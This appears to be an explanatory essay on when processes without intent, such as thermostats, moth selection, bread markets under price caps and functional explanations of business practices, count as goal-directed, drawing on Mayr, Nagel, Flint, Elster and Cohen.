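# When Optimization Without Intent, by Firms, Markets and AI Systems, Counts as Goal-Directed

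## The question and the concepts it needs

A process is goal-directed when it tends toward an outcome, and the outcome itself helps to explain or predict how it does so. People are the clearest case, since they can picture a result and act to get it. But commentators also say that markets "want" growth, or that a recommendation algorithm "tries" to keep us watching, although no trader set out to make the economy grow and the engineers may have asked only for good predictions of the next click. The language of goals comes easily here because these results keep occurring.

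Philosophers of biology have long disputed whether that language is ever literally correct, and their debate supplies most of the vocabulary. The question matters in practice when the outcome is harmful. Removing one cause of a harm may be enough if events merely drifted there, but it may achieve little if a process steers toward the harm, because something else will take that cause's place. There is also reason to be suspicious of goal attributions. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, cites psychological studies suggesting that humans have an inbuilt tendency, present from a young age, to see intention and purpose where there is none, and adds that scientists and philosophers may share it.

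### Basic terms

An *intention* is a state in which an agent represents an outcome and acts in order to bring it about. A householder who wants the living room at 20 degrees and turns the dial of a thermostat has an intention. The thermostat then works by *feedback*. It compares the room's temperature with the setting, switches the furnace on when the reading falls below 20 and switches it off when the reading rises above. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the gap between the present state and the target sets off a change that shrinks the gap. (Positive feedback widens it, as a miswired thermostat would by firing the furnace whenever the room was too warm.)

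*Selection* occurs when some variants survive or are copied more than others because of their effects. Suppose a population of moths rests on dark tree trunks, where birds find pale moths more easily. At first, one moth in ten is dark. In each generation, 60 percent of dark moths and 40 percent of pale ones live to breed, and offspring look like their parents. The ratio of dark to pale moths then starts at 1/9 and grows by half every generation, reaching (1/9) × 1.5ⁿ after *n* generations. Dark moths make up about 14 percent of the population after one generation, 56 percent after six and 94 percent after twelve.

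Both cases involve *optimization*, a process that pushes outcomes toward a narrow set of the possible states. The heated room stays close to 20 degrees, and the moths end up nearly all dark. The moths are a case of *optimization without intent* because no one chose their colour, whereas a person chose the room's temperature. The thermostat also contains a part that holds the target, while nothing in the moth population registers how many moths are dark or ought to be. That proportion results from birds eating individual moths.

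A *function* is an effect that explains why a thing is there. The furnace switch is there because it turns on the heat, and dark wings are there because they hid earlier moths from birds. When the explanation is past selection, philosophers call the function a selected effect. Okasha notes that a static feature can have a function without being the sort of thing that could have a goal. A dark wing has the function of hiding the moth, but it makes no sense to ask what the wing is aiming at. Only something that happens or acts, such as a moth's flight from a bird, could have a goal.

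### From feedback to teleonomy

By the 1940s teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had a poor reputation in science. The usual complaint was that an end lies in the future, and a future event cannot cause a present one. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to keep purpose but drop the claim that the future causes the present. The idea had a military background, as Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that this device was to forecast from tracking data where an enemy plane would be when the shell arrived.

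Rosenblueth and his co-authors considered only an object's inputs and outputs, not its inner structure. They defined behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to some other object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly motion isn't directed toward any final condition. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, where the remaining error steers the next movement. Because that error exists in the present, the behaviour can be explained without a future event causing it.

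The analysis also led Rosenblueth and colleagues to suggest that the main job of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, is to control feedback in purposeful movement. A machine that overcorrects swings past its target, then corrects too hard in the other direction and swings wider still. Patients with cerebellar disease do much the same when they lift a glass of water. The hand shakes more and more as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

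Their account is still unclear in places. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, but then allowed for purposeful behaviour without it, such as a frog's strike at a fly, which is too quick to be corrected midway. They also conceded that the phrase "may be interpreted" is vague. It leaves open whether the goal belongs to the torpedo or to the person watching it.

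Biologists faced a related problem. Critics of teleology objected to sentences such as "the turtle swims to the shore in order to lay her eggs", but it was hard to describe the turtle well without them. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word *teleonomic* for end-directed systems. According to Hennig's *Teleonomy* (2011), the word was meant to let biologists describe a system as directed to an end without also claiming that the end causes anything. (The psychologist Floyd Allport had used the adjective in 1937 to describe people by the purposes they seem to be carrying out instead of by hidden traits.) Hennig gives a good reason to separate description from explanation. Someone has to identify a pattern before anyone can explain it, and a description that assumes a theory has to be abandoned if the theory turns out to be wrong. Likewise, an economist can record that prices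 in an industry keep returning to a high level without knowing why.

Broadly, *teleonomy* is end-directedness that comes from natural selection or a built-in program rather than from foresight. The term was used more loosely at first. George Williams applied it to the study of adaptation, and Jacques Monod applied it to the objective, common to all living things, of preserving and multiplying their species. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr complained that Pittendrigh had not defined the term rigorously, and in a 1974 essay he restricted it to processes whose goal-directedness comes from the operation of a program. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, defined a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it toward a goal. Because the program is material and exists before the process starts, this account also removes the worry about backward causes.

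Mayr distinguished goal-directed processes from those that merely reach an end, which he called *teleomatic*. A stone falls until it hits the ground, and red-hot iron cools until it matches the temperature of the air around it. Natural law drives these processes until some potential runs out or an obstacle stops them, so they have an end point but no goal. Mayr held that natural selection has no goal either, because it doesn't plan and no program specifies its end state. A single moth dodging a bird is therefore teleonomic, but the slow darkening of the moth population is not. A market would seem to be like the population in this respect, unless someone could find a program that specifies the market's end state.

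Mayr argued that feedback only improves the precision with which a process reaches its goal, and that what matters is whatever starts the process (reproduced in Junger 1993, *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr*). On this view, the person who sets a thermostat determines the temperature of the house, not the thermostat itself. This is a fair point about where the setting came from, but it has little bearing on how the thermostat will respond if someone leaves a window open, which was closer to the concern of Rosenblueth and his co-authors.

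Mayr's distinction has not held up especially well. Hulswit (1996), in *Teleology*, objected that the law of gravity also controls a process and leads it toward an end, and that programs, by Mayr's own account, run just as mechanically as stones fall. Nor can we separate the two kinds of process by whether they end when a potential is used up, since a sprinter who finishes exhausted has used up a potential and was certainly pursuing a goal. Mayr had already answered a similar argument by pointing out that if predictability were enough to make a fall programmed, a stone that kills someone in the mountains would have been programmed to kill. This shows that predictability is too weak a criterion, but it does not explain what makes something coded information. Okasha adds that genes respond so heavily to their surroundings that the genome is hard to regard as a fixed set of instructions, and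 that "program" is at best a metaphor for it.

A debate about evolution also applies to markets. The biologist Francisco Ayala had argued that evolution is directed toward genetic information that improves reproductive fitness. Mayr replied that survival and reproductive success are far too general to be goals, and that by the same reasoning the goal of every evolutionary line would be extinction, since 99.9 percent of them have ended that way. Hulswit thought the comparison failed because reproductive success explains the process that produced the line, while extinction does not. Hulswit seems right on this point, whether or not evolution as a whole has a goal. A common ending is evidence of a goal only if it helps explain what came before it. Plenty of firms close, for example, but closure does not explain why firms are organised as they are.

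### Three questions under one label

Part of the trouble is that people use "goal-directed" to answer several different questions. One is the predictive question of what the system will do if something disturbs it. If a window opens, the furnace runs longer. If a collector releases pale moths until they make up half the population, dark moths will be back to about 92 percent within six generations, given the survival rates above. An observer can establish either fact without knowing how the system came about.

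Why the pattern exists is a separate question. Someone designed the thermostat, and someone else chose its setting. The moths are dark because birds ate more of the pale ones in earlier generations. Two systems may recover equally well from a disturbance but have different histories, and the history often shows where an intervention would work. Repainting the moths would have no lasting effect, because their offspring would still be dark, but changing the colour of the trunks would change which moths the birds eat and therefore the colour of later generations.

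Who is responsible for an outcome is a separate question, which neither the absence of intention nor the presence of a goal-like pattern settles. For an overheated house, it may be the householder or the manufacturer. For a change in the colour of moths, it is ordinarily no one. But if soot from a factory had blackened the trees, the owner might have to answer for the soot without ever having intended to change the moths, depending on what the owner knew and could have prevented. Similarly, showing that an industry returns to high prices after every shock does not establish whether its managers, its regulators or nobody should answer for those prices.

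Arguments about unplanned harm often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. For example, a critic might show that an outcome is hard to change and conclude that somebody must want it, while a defender might show that nobody wants it and conclude that it will go away, or that there is no one to hold accountable.

### Four positions on what a goal is

A system has a goal only if it has an internal state that represents an outcome and helps bring that outcome about. Okasha regards this as the most promising way to make goal-directedness an objective fact, and does not require the representation to be conscious.

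*A goal is a pattern of behaviour.* On this view, a system has a goal if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points (plasticity) and despite disturbances (persistence), whatever its internal workings. Rosenblueth and colleagues held a version of this view, and the philosopher Ernest Nagel later defended another.

*A goal comes from a history of selection.* A process is directed at an outcome if the process exists, or has lasted, because earlier instances of it produced that outcome. This account extends a standard theory of biological function to goals. Whether a process has a goal then depends on its past, rather than on its present behaviour as in the behavioural view.

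The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that there is no sharp line between real and "as if" intentionality, so the question is whether treating a system as having beliefs and desires helps us study it. Applied to goals, this means a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it best predicts what it will do.

The thermostat fits most of these views fairly well, since its setting can pass for a simple representation of 20 degrees and makes its behaviour easy to predict. The views differ on the moth population. It recovers from disturbance, so it roughly satisfies the behavioural view, but it contains no representation of darkness. Selection explains why the individual moths have dark wings, but the population itself was not selected from among many populations for turning dark. Describing the population as "wanting" something also doesn't help us predict anything beyond what the arithmetic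 of survival already predicts. Markets resemble the moth population in several of these respects, so the choice between these views matters for them.

Behaviour alone can also mislead. Okasha describes *Portia*, a genus of hunting spiders that detour around obstacles to reach prey they can no longer see, after what looks like a careful survey of the ground. Experiments showed that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision, without planning.

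The first test is still whether an outcome returns after a disturbance, because this requires the least knowledge of a system's internals or past. If the outcome does not return, the case for a goal is weak on most views. If it does, the next step is to find the mechanism that maintains it and determine how strong that mechanism is. For markets, this means asking how severely competition selects among firms. The mechanism must be known before anyone can say whether a harm is the goal, a means to it or a side effect, and whether the goal belongs to a person, a firm, an algorithm or the whole arrangement. Measuring goal-directedness comes after that, since a measurement needs a definite system and a candidate goal. Algorithms that learn to charge high prices are a compact case for trying all of these tests. A much larger case is gradual disempowerment, the prospect that people lose their influence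 over society step by step without any AI seeking power.

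## Testing whether the outcome returns after a disturbance

"The market always finds a way" is hard to check because it doesn't specify a system, an outcome or a range of disturbances. A checkable version would state that a system S tends toward an outcome G despite any disturbance within a range D. For a heated room, S is the room with its furnace and thermostat, G is a temperature within a degree of 20°C, and D might include open windows and frosty nights but not a power cut. The claim also needs a deadline, because a room that takes a week to warm up hasn't recovered for practical purposes. An observer has to fix all of this before the disturbance, because afterwards it is too easy to call whatever happened G.

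### Persistence and plasticity

Ernest Nagel's 1977 lectures on teleology relied on *plasticity* and *persistence*, the two signs of a goal on the behavioural view. Nagel counted reaching the goal by alternative paths or from different starting positions as plasticity, and required persistence only within limits. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau illustrates both signs with the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays near 90 percent. If the animal drinks, its kidneys remove water faster, and if it sweats, its muscles release more water into the blood. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) describe a torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship. A passing pod of whales draws it off course, and it turns back toward the ship once they have gone.

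Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines a disturbance as something that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated for it. This definition rules out much casual evidence of persistence. If bread sales drop on a day of heavy snow and recover the next morning because the snow melted, nothing in the market had to change for sales to come back. Bakers sending out vans while the snow was still on the ground would be better evidence.

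### A small target in a wide basin

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) combines the two signs in one definition. An *optimizing system* tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, despite perturbations along the way. Flint counts everything involved as part of the system. If a team of builders is sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint, the contents of the chamber tend toward a finished house. If someone knocks down a wall, the builders put it back. But if the contents are scrambled thoroughly enough, no builders are left to repair anything. The definition does not require intention, and Flint applies it to a tree, which can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down.

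One of Flint's simplest examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts from a guess *x* and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2), a small step down the slope of the function (*x*² − 2)². From a guess of 1, the first step gives 1.004, and later steps gradually raise the guess to 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the next step gives 2.916, and the guess gradually falls to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if someone changed their data like this.

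The first guess affects the outcome, although Flint writes that it can be any number. Overwriting the guess with −3 makes the program settle on −1.414. Overwriting it with 30 makes each correction overshoot by more than the last, so the guess diverges. Most claims that a system "always recovers" probably hold only within some limit like this, and a description of D should specify that limit.

Some familiar systems fail the definition. If one of several moving billiard balls is nudged, the balls are likely to come to rest in quite different places. A satellite that is nudged stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but a molecule outside the bottle does not tend to go back in. Similarly, if a price has not changed for ten years, the market might restore it after a shock, or there may simply have been no shocks.

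Persistence and plasticity are nearly the same for a ball in a bowl, because a push in mid-roll only gives the ball another starting point. This is true of any system whose present state determines what it does next, as long as the observer can see the whole state. Observers of markets rarely can. For example, households that have lived through a bread shortage may hoard flour for years, so returning the price to its earlier level does not restore the market's earlier state. It therefore makes sense to test for both persistence and plasticity.

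### Optimization in bits

Flint looks mainly at robustness. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, looks instead at how improbable the result is. The measure requires a preference ordering over the possible outcomes and some way of counting them. One counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that occurred, divides by the total, and takes the logarithm:

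bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

If 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes matches or beats the actual one, the score is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If 4 in 1,024 do, the score is 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that match or beat the actual one.

The amount of optimisation measured depends heavily on the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the baseline explicit as a default distribution, which describes what to expect if nobody acts or if they take some default action. For example, a marble dropped into a bowl whose inside is divided into 1,024 equal cells ends up in the bottom cell. That result counts as 10 bits of optimisation if the default treats every cell as equally likely, but zero bits if the default already includes gravity.

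A high score also doesn't imply that the outcome would return after a disturbance. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in 14 million has an outcome worth nearly 24 bits by their own preferences, but no tendency to win again. Markets are harder to score because it is unclear whose preference ordering to use. An observer has to supply one, and if they do so after seeing the result, they can give almost any result a high score.

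### A cap on the price of bread

Price caps are a standard example of a market "pushing back". An invented case shows how much depends on the choice of G. In one town, when a loaf is priced at *p* cents, bakers supply *p* loaves a day and 200 − *p* customers each want one. Supply equals demand at 100 cents, where the town bakes and eats 100 loaves a day. When the council caps the price at 60 cents, bakers supply 60 loaves and 140 customers want one.

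People start to arrive early. If they all put the same value on their time, the queue lengthens until only 60 of them think a loaf is worth the money plus the wait. This happens when the money and the wait add up to 140 cents, the price at which 60 people want bread. Each of them spends 60 cents in money and 80 cents' worth of time. Customers now give up more for a loaf than they did before the cap, so the common summary that the old price comes back as a queue is wrong here. The bakers receive none of the extra, so they have no reason to bake more.

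Bakers might also lower the quality, most simply by shrinking the loaf. If they sell a loaf with 60 percent of the old weight for 60 cents, customers pay the old price per gram, and the town can eat as much bread as before.

Or customers might secretly pay bakers extra. If they add 40 cents a loaf, bakers receive the old 100 cents and bake the old 100 loaves. But if bakers treat the risk of a fine as a loss of 20 cents a loaf, the side payment settles at 50 cents. Customers then pay 110 cents in all, bakers keep the equivalent of 90 after allowing for that risk, and the town gets 90 loaves.

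Finally, the council might use a lottery to decide who can buy bread, and prevent resale, side payments and smaller loaves. The winners pay 60 cents, and 80 people who would have paid that go without.

| Situation | Full cost of an old-size loaf (cents) | Bread per day (old-size loaves) | Customers who would pay that cost but get none |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Cap, with a queue | 140 | 60 | 0 |
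| Cap, with smaller loaves | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Cap, with safe side payments | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Cap, with risky side payments | 110 | 90 | 0 |
| Cap, with a strict lottery | 60 | 60 | 80 |

If G is the old posted price for a loaf, the price never returns to it while the cap lasts. If G is the old amount of bread at the old full cost, smaller loaves and safe side payments restore it completely, risky side payments restore 30 of the 40 lost loaves, and the queue restores none. If G is only that nobody willing to bear the full cost goes without, the queue also counts as a return, and only the lottery prevents one. If G is only that somebody ends up with the bread, the lottery counts too, as would any other measure the council tried. That target is as wide as the basin, which is one reason the bottle cap fails Flint's definition.

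A queue outside a bakery, a single bribe, or a baker who gives up and closes shows only that people are responding to a shortage. People would do these things whether or not the total returned to any particular level. It would be more telling if the council tried caps of 80, 60 and 40 cents in turn and the town kept eating about 100 loaves while the side payment rose from 20 to 40 to 60 cents. The side payment would then be changing by the amount needed to hold the quantity steady. It would also be telling if inspectors stamped out the side payments and the loaves then shrank until customers were paying the old price per gram, since the market would have reached the same G by another route. If the council repeals the cap and the price climbs back to 100 cents, that is evidence of plasticity, but little evidence of whether anything compensated while the cap was in force.

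In some versions of the example, the bread supply returns to its old level even though every baker and customer acts on their own situation, so the test needs evidence about the total supply. The disturbance D can also include a change of people. If newcomers bought half the bakeries and the bread supply still recovered from shocks, this would suggest what Andrew Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach its result whoever carries out the steps. Researchers can rarely disturb a real town this way, but those who study pricing algorithms can force one program to cut its price and watch how the others respond.

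### Marbles and rivers

A marble in a bowl passes the test because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns there if someone flicks it, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. According to Bedau, Nagel conceded that if such cases counted, "goal-directed" would apply to nearly every process and so would no longer distinguish anything.

Nagel's remedy was to require a certain independence between what pushes the system off course and what brings it back. The example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that throttles a steam engine when it runs too fast. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed whatever the spread of the arms. Laws of nature alone don't link the two, so the link depends on how the engine is built. With the marble, gravity and the marble's position are enough to determine the force that brings it back.

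Bedau considers several versions of this remedy and finds a counterexample to nearly every one, usually a pendulum. If the weight hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature, two independent variables govern the pendulum. If the weight is steel and has a magnet under it, two independent restoring forces act on it. The pendulum has no goal in either case. Against Nagel's final version, Bedau points out that shattering the bowl also breaks the link between the push and the return, so the marble depends on the arrangement of its system much as the engine does. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, objects more simply that a governor also obeys natural laws, and sees no principled way to separate lawlike processes from the rest.

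Bedau concludes that the approach fails because it tries to do without value. That would be a problem for the study of unplanned harm, at least if the value had to be value for people, since the harmful outcome may be good for nobody. McShea instead accepts that the marble is goal-directed to a very small degree. This seems the better reply, but it implies that passing the test once, for one kind of disturbance, means very little, and that the width of D matters most.

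Flint illustrates the difference by adding a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom of a valley. If a barrier is placed across the slope, the ball alone stops against it, while a capable robot lifts the ball over. William James had a similar test, in a passage reproduced in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers the poles, they press against the card and never go around it. Unlike the ball, the robot is vulnerable to a tiny change in its code, which could break it or make it carry the ball uphill. Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a microscopic change can give it a new target while it remains an optimizing system. A council that caps the price of bread may hope that the market is retargetable in a similar way, and that changing one number in the rules will give it a new resting point.

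A river looks more adaptable than a marble because, when it is dammed, the water rises until it spills over or flows through a gap. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) treats a similar case, rain running down the banks of a lake, as both persistent and plastic. But the only outcome that survives disturbance is that water moves to lower ground nearby, and rivers in general do not tend toward the sea. The Okavango flows into the interior of Botswana, where most of its water evaporates or passes into the air through plants, and its course does not shift to prevent this.

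Another test is whether a system that seems to seek G will ever move away from G in order to reach it. A river will not climb a ridge to reach a deeper valley on the other side. The spider *Portia* does move away from its goal when it takes detours, without any planning. A bread smuggler who drives out of town to get around a checkpoint does too, but the foresight is the smuggler's, and crediting the market with foresight would require separate evidence.

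### Failed searches and rival goals

The test can also miss real goals. A prospector may dig for years in a hill that contains no gold, so an observer who waits for the outcome will never see it. Tugby calls this the problem of failure. The natural fix is to consider what would have happened in other circumstances. For instance, if there had been gold, the prospector would have dug it out despite the obstacles. Tugby argues that the most obvious ways of making this precise either face counterexamples or become empty, and explores the alternative that goal-directedness is a real disposition that can't be reduced to such statements. The fix looks hopeless for someone searching for the largest prime number, because no change of circumstances could make one exist.

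An outcome's failure to return after a disturbance seems to be evidence against a tendency toward it, but much weaker evidence against an intention to produce it. The managers of rival firms might meet every month to fix a high price, then cheat on one another so reliably that the price never stays up. These managers intend the high price even though the market does not tend toward it.

The opposite problem is that one piece of behaviour can fit several goals. In an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, which Tugby discusses, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The crouching is equally consistent with waiting for a mouse and waiting for a bird. *Defining optimization* raises the general worry that one could describe any system as optimizing for exactly what it did, but does not regard it as a serious challenge. In practice, it becomes serious when someone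 picks G after seeing what the system did.

To test which of two goals a system has, an observer can choose a disturbance that would let one outcome return without the other. One could let a bird land near the cat and see whether the cat leaves the hole. Before the bread cap, "the town eats 100 loaves" and "nobody willing to pay the full cost goes without" were both true, so watching the uncapped market could not have shown which of them it restores. A cap that leads only to a queue shows that it restores the second, because only the second stays true. If two outcomes occur together under every disturbance anyone can arrange, the observer has to look at the mechanism instead.

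### Direction from a surrounding field

Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, try to explain why some things are persistent and plastic. They develop McShea's 2012 proposal that a thing with a goal is directed by a larger structure surrounding it, which they call a *field*. The sound of a ship fills the water around it, so a sound-guided torpedo that drifts off course can still detect the ship. Young sunflowers follow the sun from east to west, but they stop doing so in a greenhouse with a fixed lamp. The plant's genes and cells make the movement possible, but they contain no information about where the light is. Babcock and McShea distinguish this from *lateral* direction, which occurs between things of about the same size, such as colliding billiard balls, and does not produce persistence or plasticity.

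A field can consist of almost anything physical, provided it acts over a region and not just at one point, and stays stable for a long time compared with the changes it guides. McShea's example is the white-throated rail, a bird from Madagascar that reached the island of Aldabra more than 130,000 years ago. There were probably no predators there, and the birds evolved to be flightless. The sea later covered the island and they died out. When the island re-emerged, rails from Madagascar colonised it again and lost their flight again. On McShea's account, the lineage has the goal, and the island's ecology is the field that directed it to flightlessness both times.

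Whether a market fits Babcock and McShea's account depends on its role. In the one passage where they discuss a national economy at any length, the economy guides the individuals in it. They write that without market forces such as prices and interest rates, every individual would need a complete set of instructions about where to live, what job to do and what to buy. This account works well for one shopper among thousands, for whom the price of bread is the same all over town and changes slowly, but less well in a town with two bakeries, because each baker's decisions change the price that guides them. Two bakers who watch and respond to each other look more like a case of lateral direction.

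For the market itself to have the goal, something larger would have to guide the price. The best candidate is the set of conditions behind supply and demand, such as the cost of flour, local wages and the number of people to feed. These conditions extend across the town and may hold steady for a year while prices adjust within days, so they appear to qualify as a field. But the concept of a field is easy to satisfy. In their 2023 paper, Babcock and McShea acknowledge the objection that it is too broad, and reply that the concept of a mechanism is just as permissive. They may be right, but then a market's fit with the account is only weak evidence that it has a goal. An observer still has to show separately that the outcome returns after a disturbance.

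The account is more useful for deciding where to intervene. A cap changes the price but leaves the surrounding conditions alone. If the council had instead opened a bakery that sold 80 loaves a day at the market price, total supply would be *p* + 80, which equals demand at 60 cents. The town would eat 140 loaves a day without a queue. Taxpayers might well lose money on the bakery, but the market would return to 60 cents after a shock without an inspector to enforce that price.

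## Finding what keeps the outcome in place

Suppose a town's bread supply recovers after every shock. Perhaps bakers are responding to the prices customers offer, or perhaps an official quietly subsidises flour whenever supplies run short. The recoveries might look identical from outside, but if they depend on the official, they will stop when the official retires. To know how long an outcome will last, or how to change it, an observer has to find out what brings it back.

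A common answer is that a practice exists because of what it brings about. Firms pay bonuses, for example, because bonuses raise profits. This seems to require backward causation, since the profits come after the bonuses. Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, accepts that a single event can't be explained by its consequences. Consequences can help explain a recurring pattern, though, because the effects of one occurrence can be among the causes of the next. A baby cries on Monday and a parent picks it up, so it cries more readily on Tuesday, and the comfort explains the habit of crying but not the first cry.

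Psychologists call this process reinforcement. In selection, consequences also affect what happens later, but by changing the mix of individuals in a population, even if no individual changes.

Neither reinforcement nor selection reliably produces what deliberate choice would. Elster describes animals that can press two levers, where one gives a reward after a varying number of presses and the other after a varying time. The best strategy is to press the first lever most of the time and check the timed one now and then, but animals that learn by reinforcement press the timed lever far too often. Selection has a different weakness, because it can't favor a change that brings a loss now and a gain later. Suppose bakeries could cut their costs by kneading with machines, but would lose money in the year it took to learn. If every bakery that has a bad year closes, the survivors will be the ones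 that still knead by hand, whereas an owner with savings and foresight could sit out the loss. Because different mechanisms produce different mistakes, a system's mistakes can be better evidence of its mechanism than its successes.

### Two meanings of "function"

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that X has the function F if X is there because it does F. Christopher Boorse soon raised a difficult case, in which gas leaking from a laboratory hose knocks out the scientist who was about to repair it. The leak is now there because it releases gas, but releasing gas doesn't seem to be its function.

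Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by tying functions to past selection, as with the moths' dark wings. On this *selected-effects* account the leak has no function, since it has no ancestors and has not outlasted any rivals. (It is still a useful warning about unplanned harm. A fraud that ruins the only newspaper able to expose it may last for years in much the same way, without any selection.)

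In *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025) draw out some consequences of the account for social science. A maker's intentions don't determine a thing's function. People make amulets to ward off ghosts, but no amulet has ever warded off a ghost, so that effect can't be why people keep making them. Bulldogs have squashed faces because people like the look, though it does nothing to help a bulldog survive. If the selection behind a function stops, the thing loses that function, even if it persists from habit. Selection can only spread or preserve what already exists, so it can't explain where the first example came from.

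In 1975, Robert Cummins proposed a rival account, in which a part's function is its contribution to something a larger system can do. A heart's function in the circulation of blood is to pump. For a doctor with a stethoscope, the heart's thump also has a diagnostic function, although that is not why hearts thump. Cummins did not mean his account to explain why hearts exist. In a passage quoted in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, he holds that explaining why a structure is present means specifying the causes that produced it. Jackson (2002), in *Functional explanation in economics*, adds that some other part might have done the same job equally well, which is a reason to keep a part's function separate from the explanation of its presence.

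The two accounts answer different questions, so there is little need to choose between them. The danger is in treating an answer to one question as an answer to the other. This distinction can even affect how a classic is read. According to *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science*, the sociologist Émile Durkheim claimed that the division of labour exists in order to promote social solidarity. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa think he claimed only that it has this effect, and was careful not to infer why it arose.

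If something doesn't have a particular effect, selection can't have favoured it for that effect. For example, many organisations adopt formal policies that they never carry out, so technical efficiency can't explain those policies. The policies may instead win approval from outsiders or protect leaders from legal liability.

### Five conditions and a bakery

In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster set out five conditions for a functional explanation. A hypothetical business routine can meet all five. A region has 100 bakeries, 20 of which pay for ovens out of savings and refuse to borrow because their owners grew up believing that debt is shameful. Every few years sales slump, and 20 percent of these bakeries close, compared with 60 percent of the rest. Former apprentices of the surviving bakeries then take over the empty premises and run bakeries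 there the way they learned to.

In Elster's conditions, X is the practice, F is one of its effects and Z is a group of people or organisations.

1. *X causes F.* A bakery that refuses loans has no repayments to make, so it can last longer on low sales.
2. *F benefits Z.* Here Z is the group of bakeries that refuse loans, and more of them stay open. Customers are outside the group and may well lose, because bakeries build fewer ovens in good years and bread costs more.
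3. *The people who do X do not intend F.* The owners avoid debt out of shame, without any thought of the next slump.
4. *The people in Z do not recognise F, or at least do not see that X causes it.* The owners put their survival down to the quality of their bread.
5. *F maintains X through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.* Low fixed costs keep these bakeries open, the open bakeries train apprentices, and the apprentices carry the rule into the premises of bakeries that failed.

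After one slump, 16 bakeries that refuse loans and 32 others remain. A third of the survivors therefore refuse loans, and so do a third of the newcomers they trained. Although nobody planned it or had to notice it, the ratio of bakeries that refuse loans to those that don't doubles with each slump, so their share rises from 20 percent to 33, then 50, 67 and 80 percent.

Elster's main complaint was that most functional explanations assume the feedback loop instead of showing it. A writer finds that a practice has some benefit and assumes that the benefit keeps the practice going. Elster rejected, for example, the explanations that blood feuds exist because they hold a population at a sustainable size, and that tipping exists because customers can monitor waiters more efficiently than owners can. Even if feuds do limit the population, it is hard to see how that would make the next family take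 revenge.

The loop matters a great deal in the bakery example. Suppose newcomers take their view of debt from their parents instead of from the bakery that trained them, so that one in five refuses loans after every slump. The first four conditions still hold, and the rule still helps bakeries survive, but its share levels off at about 43 percent. Checking only the benefit would not have shown whether the rule would take over the region or stay in the minority.

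Elster also complained that some Marxist writers let nothing count against their theory. They said that a government policy served capitalism if it helped employers, and served capitalism in the long run if it hurt them. Elster suspected that this kind of reasoning comes from a general urge to find meaning, and compared it to the way the brain fills in gaps in what we see. Near Paris, Elster once misread a sign for the Rue Aristide Briand as "Rue Auguste Blanqui" and began to wonder why a wealthy suburb would honour a violent revolutionary.

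The complaint seems right, at least as a demand for evidence, but it does not rule out functional explanation in principle. Elster accepts that an efficient routine could spread among firms when those without it go bankrupt or copy those that have it, but he doubts that this explains much in modern economies.

### Can a law do without a mechanism?

In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended Marx's claim that societies have the economic structures they do because those structures promote the growth of productive power. Marx had not described a mechanism that would bring this about. Cohen answered that a functional explanation can rest on a *consequence law*, which an observer may be able to establish before finding the mechanism.

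AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation*, a summary of an essay by Elster, gives the form of the law as "If (if A, then B), then A". The part in brackets describes a situation in which A would bring about B, and the law is that A occurs in such situations. For the bakeries, the law might be that if refusing loans would help a region's bakeries survive, they come to refuse loans. This involves no backward causation, because even before anyone adopts the rule, it is true that the rule would help.

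An observer could test this law without knowing anything about apprentices, by comparing regions where sales slump badly with regions where they are steady. If the rule becomes common only where it would help, that is some reason to think its usefulness explains its presence.

Cohen's favourite precedent was Darwin. In a 1980 letter to The New York Review of Books, Cohen argued that people had explained the features of species by their usefulness before Darwin found the mechanism, and that Darwin's discovery vindicated them. Peter Singer replied that a Darwinian can explain the giraffe's neck by how differences in neck length affected the survival and reproduction of earlier giraffes, without appealing to "value to the species".

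Singer's correction matters because selection can favour a trait that is bad for the group. In one of Elster's examples, a fish that moves to the middle of its school is safer from predators, so the habit spreads. The school becomes more compact and easier to attack, and every fish ends up worse off. Someone who looked for a benefit to the school would find none and might wrongly conclude that selection did not produce the habit. Similarly, a practice that harms an industry may spread if each firm that adopts it does better than its competitors.

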